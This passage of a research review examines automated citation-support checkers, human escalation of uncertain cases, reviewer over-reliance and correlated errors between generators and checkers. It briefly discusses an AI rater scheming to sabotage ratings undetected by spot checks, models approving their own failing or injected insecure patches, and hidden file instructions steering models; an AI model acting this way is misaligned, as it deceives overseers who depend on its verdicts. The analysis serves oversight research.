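Goo and colleagues then ran the five checkers on new material. Four open models answered research questions, either without a search system or using the published methods of two research assistants, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest. Part of that gap comes from differences between the set-ups, but even on identical answers, the strictest checker judged three to six times as many citations unsupported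 as the most lenient one did. Someone comparing two published rates could easily mistake a difference between checkers for a difference between AI systems.

The checkers also flagged different citations. On 300 citations from these answers, any two of the three scored checkers gave the same verdict 83–92% of the time, but most of that agreement was on citations that both approved. Goo and colleagues measured agreement on flags alone by dividing twice the number of citations that both checkers flagged by the total number of flags from the two. This score is 1 if the two checkers flag exactly the same citations and 0 if they share none, and it was only 0.27 to 0.30.

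Their published rates imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 citations, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa-NLI 53. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o had only five flags in common, so 10 of their 33 flags matched, an agreement of 0.30. These two checkers disagree about which citations are bad. AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI shared nine flags, an agreement of 0.27, but this low figure mostly reflects how many more citations DeBERTa-NLI flags. Even if all 13 of AttrScore-3B's flags had been among the 53, the agreement would have been only 0.39. Because the samples of flags are small, the plausible range for AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

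Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict checkers rejecting good citations. The SciFact results make this likely, but they can't show how much of the rise it explains. On SciFact, DeBERTa-NLI approved 25% of good citations and 3% of bad ones. At those rates it would approve at most 25% of any collection, but it approved 82% of the 300 new citations, so its error rates on the new answers must be very different. People would have to label a sample of the new answers to find out whether 3% or 18% is closer to the truth. Goo and colleagues similarly advise anyone using their method for guaranteeing a catch rate to first label about 200 flagged citations from the system in question.

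### When experts are stricter than the model

Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2026) examined a benchmark for systems that write computer science research reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. The benchmark uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge citations. In the first comparison, experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the model, so the researchers ran a follow-up in which the experts and the model judged the same claims.

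Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing assessed 80 claims, each with its citations and source excerpts. They were to label a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it. They agreed with the model on 69% of claims. Agreement was 75% on the easier question of whether a particular citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the model had labeled the claim fully supported and the researcher had not.

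The model and the researchers disagreed on about 25 of the 80 claims. The model was more lenient on about 21 of these and stricter on about four. If the researchers were right, the model overstated the share of fully supported claims by about 20 percentage points.

The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without Elicit, agreement between the model and the researchers rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. Hwang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that unclear writing caused much of the disagreement, but the model and the researchers still disagreed about full support for a quarter of the remaining claims. Unclear claims are also a problem for oversight, because a model's approval of a citation doesn't help much if a specialist can't tell what the sentence asserts.

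The follow-up doesn't show how often two researchers would have agreed on the same claim, so there is no human benchmark for the 69% figure. It also doesn't show that models are lenient in general. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges at TREC, but it rejected more than half of the good citations in SciFact. A checker's strictness depends on the material and the instructions as well as the model, and measuring it requires comparing the checker's verdicts with human labels.

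Using human judgment as the standard also requires choosing which people to rely on. Hwang and colleagues had experts compare pairs of reports, first on questions in or near their field, and then on questions the experts had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The model's choice of which report had more fully supported claims matched the experts' choice on 63% of pairs in the first case and 53% in the second. Hwang and colleagues suggest that deeper knowledge gives people more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs. The two sets had only 60 and 75 pairs, on different questions, so the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a checker that agrees well with ordinary raters may agree less well with the people best able to judge.

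### Which reasons for human involvement apply to support

The evidence so far concerns today's checkers, which may improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ask whether people will still be needed if AI raters become better than human raters. Their own AI rater was already more accurate overall than the people they hired to check facts, but they give three reasons for keeping people involved.

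Their first reason is that AI capability is uneven. An AI rater may be better on average and still fail unexpectedly on certain problems, and a team of people and models may be harder to fool than either alone. This clearly applies to checking support, where Zhang and colleagues' checker did well on clinical quotations and Qian and colleagues' did poorly on legal answers. But this reason supports using whichever judge is better on a given kind of case, so it supports keeping human judgment only while checkers have weak spots that people can cover.

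The second reason is about human values. Jain and colleagues argue that people's preferences keep changing, and that people are right by definition on questions about those preferences. But much of support checking doesn't depend on preferences. If a trial reports only that deaths fell by 30% among all its patients, that doesn't show a 30% fall among patients over 65, whatever anyone prefers. Clarke and Dietz's claim that only people can supply a gold standard is therefore weaker for support than for relevance, which depends on what is useful to someone.

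Values do matter in deciding how much background knowledge a reader may bring to the passage, when a missing detail reduces full support to partial support, and how many false alarms are acceptable for each bad citation caught. A hospital and a film-trivia site could reasonably give different answers. People need to make these decisions and revisit them occasionally, but that takes far less work than judging every citation.

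Jain and colleagues' third reason is trust. A sufficiently capable AI rater might scheme, meaning that it might sabotage its ratings to pursue its own aims. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against it. A small entailment classifier that checks support by reading one claim and one passage is unlikely to scheme, but the worry is more serious if the checker is a highly capable general model, especially a copy of the generator.

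Because the task is narrow, a person can check any verdict by comparing the claim with its cited source. But spot checks work much better against widespread errors than against rare, deliberate ones. If one in 1,000 of a checker's approvals were deliberately wrong, a random sample of 200 approvals would miss every wrong one about 82% of the time. Human gold labels are therefore necessary for trusting such a checker, but a sample of ordinary size would not be enough.

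### What if the gold labels are wrong?

Critics of the human standard reply that human judgment is itself unreliable, and the faulty benchmark labels that Seo, Han and colleagues found support this. More recent work suggests that people miss many errors that models find. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in news summaries from two widely used collections. Two people then re-judged cases where the models and the original human label did not all agree. When both models agreed and contradicted the label, the final verdict matched theirs in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other.

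When the models contradict a human label, their objections seem more trustworthy than their approvals. In 44 of these cases, both models flagged an unsupported statement in a summary labeled as having none, and the final verdict matched theirs in 43. In the other 40, the models approved a summary labeled as faulty, and the final verdict matched theirs in only 27.

However, the study's design favored the models. The two adjudicators, who had also helped write the paper, saw the models' reasons as well as the original label. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a majority vote that included the two models' verdicts. A model's persuasive explanation could have swayed the adjudicators, particularly since the original annotators had no chance to explain their labels. Soboroff suggests using a model to detect assessors' mistakes but warns against simply asking assessors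 whether they meant a different answer, because people tend to trust the computer too much.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, gives models a more limited role. GPT-5 helped select passages for a second look, including 389 chosen because it disagreed with at least one annotator. Human adjudicators then decided which of the 834 selected passages contained errors, and most did. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does more to keep the human review independent. It tested whether bad labels explained the difference between two automatic judges, GPT-6 Astra and JEV, by having cases adjudicated without showing the human the benchmark's labels. The review also included a sample of cases that both judges had got right. On one benchmark, the judges disagreed on 69 items, and the human sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, so the labels had, if anything, understated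 the gap. The test covered general judgments of answers, not citation support, but it shows that a noisy benchmark can still rank two judges correctly.

Some apparent mistakes in gold labels arise because people and checkers are given different evidence. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made when checking citations and traced about 27% of them to this cause. The annotators could read the whole web page, while the model received only an extract. Giving both the same text would fix this problem.

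Even careful re-judging can go wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' examples of a faulty label, an annotator accepted the cited extract as support for the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. They call this impossible to justify. But the extract says that by 2026 Ireland will have been absent from the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier", which gives 2002, and the annotator seems to have worked this out.

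Mistakes like these matter most when bad citations are rare. Suppose 50 of the same 1,000 citations are bad, and human raters miss 10 of them and wrongly reject 19 of the 950 good ones. Their labels are 97% accurate, but they list 59 citations as bad when only 40 of those are. Measured against these labels, a perfect checker would appear to catch 40 of 59 bad citations, or 68%, and 10 of its correct flags would count as false alarms. Soboroff's ceiling applies here because these labels couldn't distinguish a perfect checker from a mediocre one.

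A human standard is still needed when labels are noisy, because in these studies, as at TREC, finding the wrong labels took further human judgment. A smaller set of labels from several careful people would be a more defensible standard than one hurried rater's verdict. These people would judge the same text as the checker and re-examine disputed cases, along with some undisputed ones, without knowing who or what gave each verdict. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think new ways of obtaining them may be necessary once nobody can tell an AI's ratings from an expert's. Support checking may reach that point later than most tasks, because the evidence is on the page, but a passage from a specialized proof or a legal judgment can already be too difficult for most raters to assess.

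## The case for sending only uncertain cases to people

A checker can decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. Having people judge every case costs too much, but they would catch some of the checker's mistakes, so it makes sense to give them the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that this approach modestly improved fact-checking. Follow-up studies on other kinds of task have found almost no gain.

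### How the rule works

The checker reads a claim and its passage and gives a verdict and a confidence. If the confidence is above a preset threshold, the verdict stands without human review. Otherwise the case goes to one or more people, and their verdict replaces the checker's. Suppose the threshold is 0.62 and the checker wrongly approves the claim that the heart drug cut deaths by 30% in patients over 65. If its confidence is 0.58, a person will see the claim and might notice that the passage gives no figure for older patients, but if its confidence is 0.9, the mistake will go through.

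Escalation changes only the verdicts on the cases that people judge, so its effect on overall accuracy is easy to work out:

gain = share of cases escalated × (people's accuracy on those cases − the checker's accuracy on those cases)

Sending only uncertain cases to people is worthwhile only if the checker is less accurate when its confidence is low. Otherwise, the escalated cases are much like the rest, and a checker that is more accurate than people overall will probably be more accurate on these too. People must also be more accurate than the checker on the cases they receive. Low confidence doesn't guarantee this, since a passage that is hard for a model may be just as hard for a person.

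### The DeepMind experiment

Jain and colleagues tried the rule on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The gold label for each sentence was the majority judgment of three raters with special training in fact-checking.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as its confidence. With only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.62 sent people only the sentences on which the runs were close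 to evenly divided. For example, if 33 runs split 21 to 12, confidence was 0.64 and the researchers kept the AI's verdict, but a split of 20 to 13 lowered confidence to 0.61 and the sentence went to people.

The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They had passed a general competence screen but were not fact-checking specialists. They could search the web, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. Combining the AI with the human raters, using a threshold of 0.62, raised accuracy to 89.3%.

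| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority of people right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The percentages for the 1,638 sentences are calculated from the other two rows. The paper's appendix gives the majority's overall accuracy as 84.7%, and using that figure would raise the 82% to 87%, still below the AI. The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. People's accuracy also fell on those sentences, but by less, so they did better than the AI on them.

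The 280 escalated sentences are 14.6% of the set, and people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them. Multiplying the two gives 1.6 points, which is the whole rise from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

Escalation was more accurate than having people judge everything, and it needed about 1,500 ratings instead of 10,500. At the raters' average speed, that is roughly 60 hours of work instead of 420. Compared with using the AI alone, those 60 hours produced a net 30 corrections, or one every two hours. Spending two hours per correction may be worthwhile for sentences about drug doses but not for trivia.

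Even flawless reviewers could not have raised the total above about 93.5%, because more than half of the AI's mistakes were on sentences above the threshold, which no reviewer would have seen.

The researchers also chose 0.62 after seeing which thresholds did best on these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which suggests that the gain did not depend on one exact setting. When they later collected fresh human ratings, 0.62 worked again and gave 90.3%. But the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same, so this did not test the threshold on new material.

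### What reviewers should see

By the time a case reaches a person, the AI has already searched, quoted and reasoned about it, so hiding that work seems wasteful. Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task to find out how much of it to show. Raters had no help in one version and saw different parts of the AI's output in the other nine. Each version had about 72 raters, and nobody took part in more than one. For three of the versions, the table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 uncertain sentences.

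| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and judgment | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw everything except the AI's confidence did best when the AI was right, but did much worse than people with no help when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, where people follow the AI into mistakes they would have avoided alone. It defeats the purpose of escalation, because the reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors, which occur in about 40% of the escalated sentences.

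Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its judgment with either its reasoning or a confidence score. When they saw the judgment alone, they did somewhat worse on the AI's mistakes, but the drop was small enough to be chance. Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7% overall). A one-round debate, in which raters saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, also made little difference (64.9%), perhaps because there was so much to read.

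Raters relied too much on the AI even though every display warned them that it might be misleading. Some raters could also earn a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unassisted raters did better on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and judgment still accepted its mistakes.

The benefit of showing only evidence is less certain than the harm from showing judgments. Raters shown only evidence scored 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. But there were nine comparisons with unassisted raters, and if they were independent, chance would produce at least one gap that large nearly a fifth of the time. Showing only evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays.

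Jain and colleagues then ran the evidence-only version again with more raters to take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, 24 points ahead of the AI, and the combination of human and AI judgments reached 91.3%. This is the study's best result, but it reflects both majority voting and practice. The researchers opened this round to all previous participants, so many of the raters had practice that those behind the 89.3% figure lacked.

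Results from a later wave suggest that practice mattered a good deal. Single raters with no help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the uncertain ones they scored 74.1%, almost as high as the 75.1% that single raters had reached with evidence in the previous round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, as the combination reached 90.5% with it and 90.3% without. The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, judgment and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Even with that display, the combination still beat the AI alone, so the later wave supports escalation more strongly than it supports assisting the reviewers.

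These results make it more plausible that human judges in the TREC study were deferring to GPT-4o when they agreed with it more often after seeing its label. But TREC showed its judges a bare label, and Jain and colleagues found no clear over-reliance with that kind of display.

A study by Australia's national science agency comes closer to support checking, because participants compared statements with a given source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people judge answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article. Another had three paragraphs from it, which a standard search method had picked for their overlap with the answer. A third had an AI-written explanation. The people with paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full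 article, and faster. Those with explanations were also fast but caught fewer of the wrong answers.

The explanations in this study were unusually one-sided because the prompt told the model to justify each answer whether or not it was correct, though the model sometimes pointed out the mistake anyway. A checker that explained its actual verdict might mislead reviewers less. But when it wrongly approves a citation, it will also tend to give reasons for approving it, so the reviewer would read a similarly one-sided explanation. For more complex answers, Irons and colleagues suggest giving people the whole source, since a few paragraphs can leave out information they need.

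Not every study finds that explanations cause over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested people on fact-checking when they could see an AI's prediction and open the evidence documents with one click. About two-thirds of participants opened every document, and nearly all opened at least one for each claim. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Easy access to the source may therefore offset some of the harm. It can't prevent all of it, because the AI's reasoning misled the DeepMind raters even though the same display included quotations and links.

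On this evidence, the safest design for support checking is to show the reviewer the claim and the passage, perhaps with the relevant sentences highlighted, but not the checker's verdict or reasons. This adds little work, because the reviewer has to read the passage anyway.

### Follow-ups on other tasks

Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study, has since led two projects on whether the gain extends to a wider range of tasks. Both set their thresholds on one group of questions and tested them on another, which fixes a weakness of the original study, but neither is an independent replication.

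The earlier of the two, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5-mini as the AI and more than 420 people from Prolific. Its 1,586 questions covered factual search, reading comprehension, science, reasoning and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. The researchers used 40% of the questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and the remaining 952 for testing. The figures below for combining people and AI are from the best routing rule they tried.

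| Test questions | AI alone | Majority of people | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search (180) | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| Reading a long text (180) | 80.6% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| All (952) | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule out a gain of zero. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so escalation could improve accuracy only a little. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance.

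People also had no advantage where the AI was least sure. On the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence, the majority answer from people was right 35.2% of the time and the AI's answer 37.7%. Factual search was an exception, with people getting nine of its 20 least certain questions right and the AI six. That three-question difference equals the entire gain on factual search.

Checking whether a citation supports a claim is more like reading comprehension than factual search, which is a reason to doubt that the DeepMind gain would carry over to it. People who can search the web may find a page that the AI missed, but when the text is fixed, they can add only a better reading of the same words. On the 16 least certain reading questions, the AI got 62.5% right and people got 37.5%. But 16 questions are very few, and finding an answer in a long text is more tedious than comparing one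 claim with a short passage.

The second project found a different obstacle. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans by AI agents and transcripts that might contain deception. They separate two quantities that overall accuracies hide: "opportunity", the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and "risk", the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right. Escalation helps only if the cases sent to people contain more opportunity than risk.

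Choosing well between people and the model could have made answers much more accurate here. Majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect router, one that always picked the correct answer when either had it, would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

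The real routers captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, routing scored on average 0.3 points below using only people or only AI, whichever was more accurate, although some combinations did gain. People could have contributed a lot, but the confidence scores did not identify the cases where their help was needed.

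Over-reliance also returned. Some raters saw the model's three most likely answers, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores. On the items that Sonnet had got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without these suggestions and 20.6% of the time with them. On factual questions, the majority's overall accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with the suggestions, which the model had produced without searching the web. Raters may have picked one of the suggestions instead of looking for the answer themselves. The researchers can't confirm that they assigned raters to the versions at random, so differences between the groups of raters could explain some of these results.

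Neither project tested citation support, and Shi and colleagues deliberately left out tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so the results don't show that escalation fails for citations. The results do show that a gain on one task can't be assumed on another, and that both accuracies have to be measured against gold labels on the escalated cases.

### Escalation for citations and documents

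Nobody seems to have repeated the DeepMind experiment on citation support with a confidence threshold, human reviewers and independent gold labels, though several systems from 2026 use parts of the design.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), researchers at the consulting firm PwC, used disagreement between models as the sign of uncertainty. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, they had six models judge whether the cited source supported the claim in 624 claim-citation pairs. The models were unanimous on 509 pairs and split on the other 115, or 18%. A human reviewer looked at every pair and settled the split ones. On those, each model matched the reviewer's final label only 43–67% of the time. If the reviewer was right, disagreement was a good sign that a case needed a person.

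This procedure was meant to build a benchmark, not to test escalation, so it saved no labor. The researchers also planted errors in about 60% of the claims, and the models might disagree less often on ordinary reports. More importantly, one reviewer who worked from the models' decisions can't serve as an independent standard. The over-reliance results give reason to worry that the reviewer deferred to the models, particularly where all six agreed.

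*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a system for extracting data from clinical trial protocols that used confidence scores. Two experts reviewed the 40 items on which a model was least confident and overturned its decision on five. They overturned none in a random sample of 24 other items. This fits the idea that the model is more often right when it is more confident, though the numbers are small. If the true error rate had been one in eight in both groups, a random sample of 24 would still have contained no errors about 4% of the time.

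The random sample is worth copying. Reviewers who see only uncertain cases learn nothing about the verdicts the checker kept, so they can't tell whether the threshold is in the right place. Reviewing randomly chosen cases from above the threshold would let them estimate the checker's error rate there, although measuring a low rate would take far more than 24 cases.

A simpler policy ignores confidence and sends people every citation that the checker doesn't approve. The legal checker tested by Qian and colleagues could work this way, since it caught most of the bad claims in their sample. But three-quarters of that sample were flagged claims, because the researchers drew equal numbers from each of the checker's four verdicts. If the checker instead approved 80 claims out of 100, then at the sample's error rates about 25 of those approvals would be wrong, and 16 of the 20 flags would be right.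 Reviewers would see 16 of the 41 bad claims, or 39%. They would also miss any claim that the system failed to split out of the answer, because it would have no verdict.

Some designs give the AI another try before involving a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model that is unsure whether an answer is correct searches the web and judges again with what it finds. It flags the case for human review only if it is still unsure, and the method has a formal limit on its error rate. A citation checker could similarly read more of the cited source. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the missing support was in guideline sections that the quotations had left out, so this step could settle many doubtful cases without human review.

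Sending people only the uncertain cases leaves them with fewer but harder ones. In the DeepMind experiment, crowd workers did better than an AI that was nearly evenly divided on everyday facts. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini did at least as well as crowd workers on most of the questions where it was least sure, and the researchers suggest that domain experts might have done better. When a strong checker is unsure about a technical source, the reviewer would probably have to be a specialist. None of these experiments measured whether specialists do better than the checker on the cases it escalates.

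## Whether a checker misses the same errors its generator makes

A checker can't catch a bad citation if it makes the same mistake as the generator. Suppose both treat a trial in adults aged 40 to 85 as evidence about patients over 65 in particular. The generator writes that the drug cut deaths by 30% in the older group, the checker approves the claim, and no human reviews it unless the checker is unsure enough to escalate it. Models from different companies share many mistakes when they answer questions from memory. There is much less evidence about checkers that are given the cited passage.

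### How two models come to share a mistake

Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so a misconception that is common online can end up in all of them. Companies also build several products on one base model, a general model that is later trained for particular uses. Developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs, which can pass on the older model's mistakes.

Connections between models aren't always public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of such questions, which is unsurprising because one appears to be the other with vision added. But a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87%, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection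 between them.

A generator and its checker can learn the same false claim in training. Suppose both were trained on news stories claiming that the heart drug works especially well in older people. The generator writes the claim about patients over 65, and the checker accepts it because it matches those stories, despite the missing figure. The same error can occur when the claim is true, since a true claim can still lack support from its cited passage.

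A checker and a generator can misread a source in the same way even if neither has beliefs about the subject. For example, both might assume that a group's average holds for every part of the group. At TREC, GPT-4o confused police with security specialists, so it would probably approve claims from any generator that made the same mistake.

Checkers may also favor familiar text, regardless of its content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, who found that model judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a bias toward its own output could be one case of a broader bias toward predictable text.

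### How overlapping errors hide bad citations

A standard formula gives the rate at which two models are wrong on the same case. To apply it to citations, take a large pool of claims that their cited passages do not support. Suppose the generator, if asked, would wrongly accept a share p₁ of them, and the checker a share p₂. Let E₁ be 1 when the generator is wrong about a claim and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ the same way for the checker. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average over the pool is the joint error rate.

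The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is this average minus p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation r. Rearranging,

joint error = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what correlation adds. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the first term is 0.5%. The standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2.0 percentage points. The two can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so the rate at which both are wrong is at most 5%.

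| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the generator's errors that the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 50% |

The checker's false-acceptance rate on the whole pool is 5% in every row. But a generator that tries to cite properly will mostly write claims it would accept, so its bad citations come mainly from the 10% that it wrongly accepts. With a correlation of 0.3, the checker accepts a quarter of those. A false-acceptance rate measured on other text can therefore understate the rate on the generator's own errors, in this example by a factor of five.

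This is a particular problem for benchmarks with planted errors, such as the one PwC's researchers built by altering claims. A checker might spot nearly all the planted errors and still miss the errors a particular generator tends to make. The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by having people label the generator's own citations, but its result applies only to that pair of generator and checker.

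The example probably exaggerates the problem, because generators also make slips that they would reject on a second reading. A checker with identical weaknesses could still catch those.

A correlation of 0.3 between two models' errors is realistic, at least for open models giving quick verdicts. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge the same claims in five datasets. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes too often, the average correlation was 0.25. On average, a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Independent errors would account for 9.3 percentage points of this and correlation for the other 4.0, so most of the overlap arose because the models were often wrong.

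Correlation matters more when both models are accurate, because the product p₁p₂ shrinks faster than the correlation term as error rates fall. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, the correlation term accounts for about four-fifths of the joint error. As systems become more capable, a checker's average accuracy therefore becomes a poorer guide to how many of the generator's mistakes it will catch.

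### Wrong answers that models have in common

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so random picks would match a third of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks.

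On Hugging Face, being from the same company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on wrong answers, and having the same architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they were unrelated. The researchers estimate that on Helm, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models do.

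Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. If one wrong option is especially plausible, unrelated models may all choose it, as students do, and the agreement expected from random guessing is then too low a baseline. Mistakes in the answer key also make models appear to share errors, because two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. This would affect the most accurate models most, so it could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

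Kim and colleagues then showed how shared errors affect automatic grading by using one model, the judge, as the answer key for marking other models. For example, suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they gave the same wrong answer on 5 of those 15, the judge would mark 55 + 5 = 60 answers correct, which happens to be the right total. If they gave the same wrong answer on 9, it would mark 55 + 9 = 64 correct. In the study, judges generally overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

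Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favor models that resemble them. To measure resemblance they designed CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. They agree if both are right, or if both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full measure uses the probability that a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another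 gives them 49% and 51%, the models therefore count as nearly alike, though their top choices differ.

Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, relying on their own knowledge rather than an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

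Good models resemble good judges partly because both are often right, so Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model under evaluation. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. Among the Qwen and Llama judges it was weaker for larger models, while the two Gemma judges, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, both had a correlation of 0.65. These results don't show that resemblance causes the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and Goel and colleagues don't know how to do that.

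They also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, to limit the effect of companies training models on their own earlier ones. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend. Much more capable models have come out since this 2025 study, and the trend may or may not hold for them.

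### Judging their own output

A generator used as the checker may also be lenient toward its own output. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had ten models rate code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to the one that had produced them. Models tended to be more lenient in the follow-up, though not in every combination of model and task.

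In one experiment, models rated patches for real software problems, and automatic tests showed which patches worked. Ratings given in a fresh conversation ranked a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's own previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same response. GPT-5's ratings rose most for patches that didn't work, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in the files to make models write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the patch appeared to be its own work.

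Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the output and saw it in its own earlier turn, so tests on code written by people or another model make self-checking look safer than it is. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

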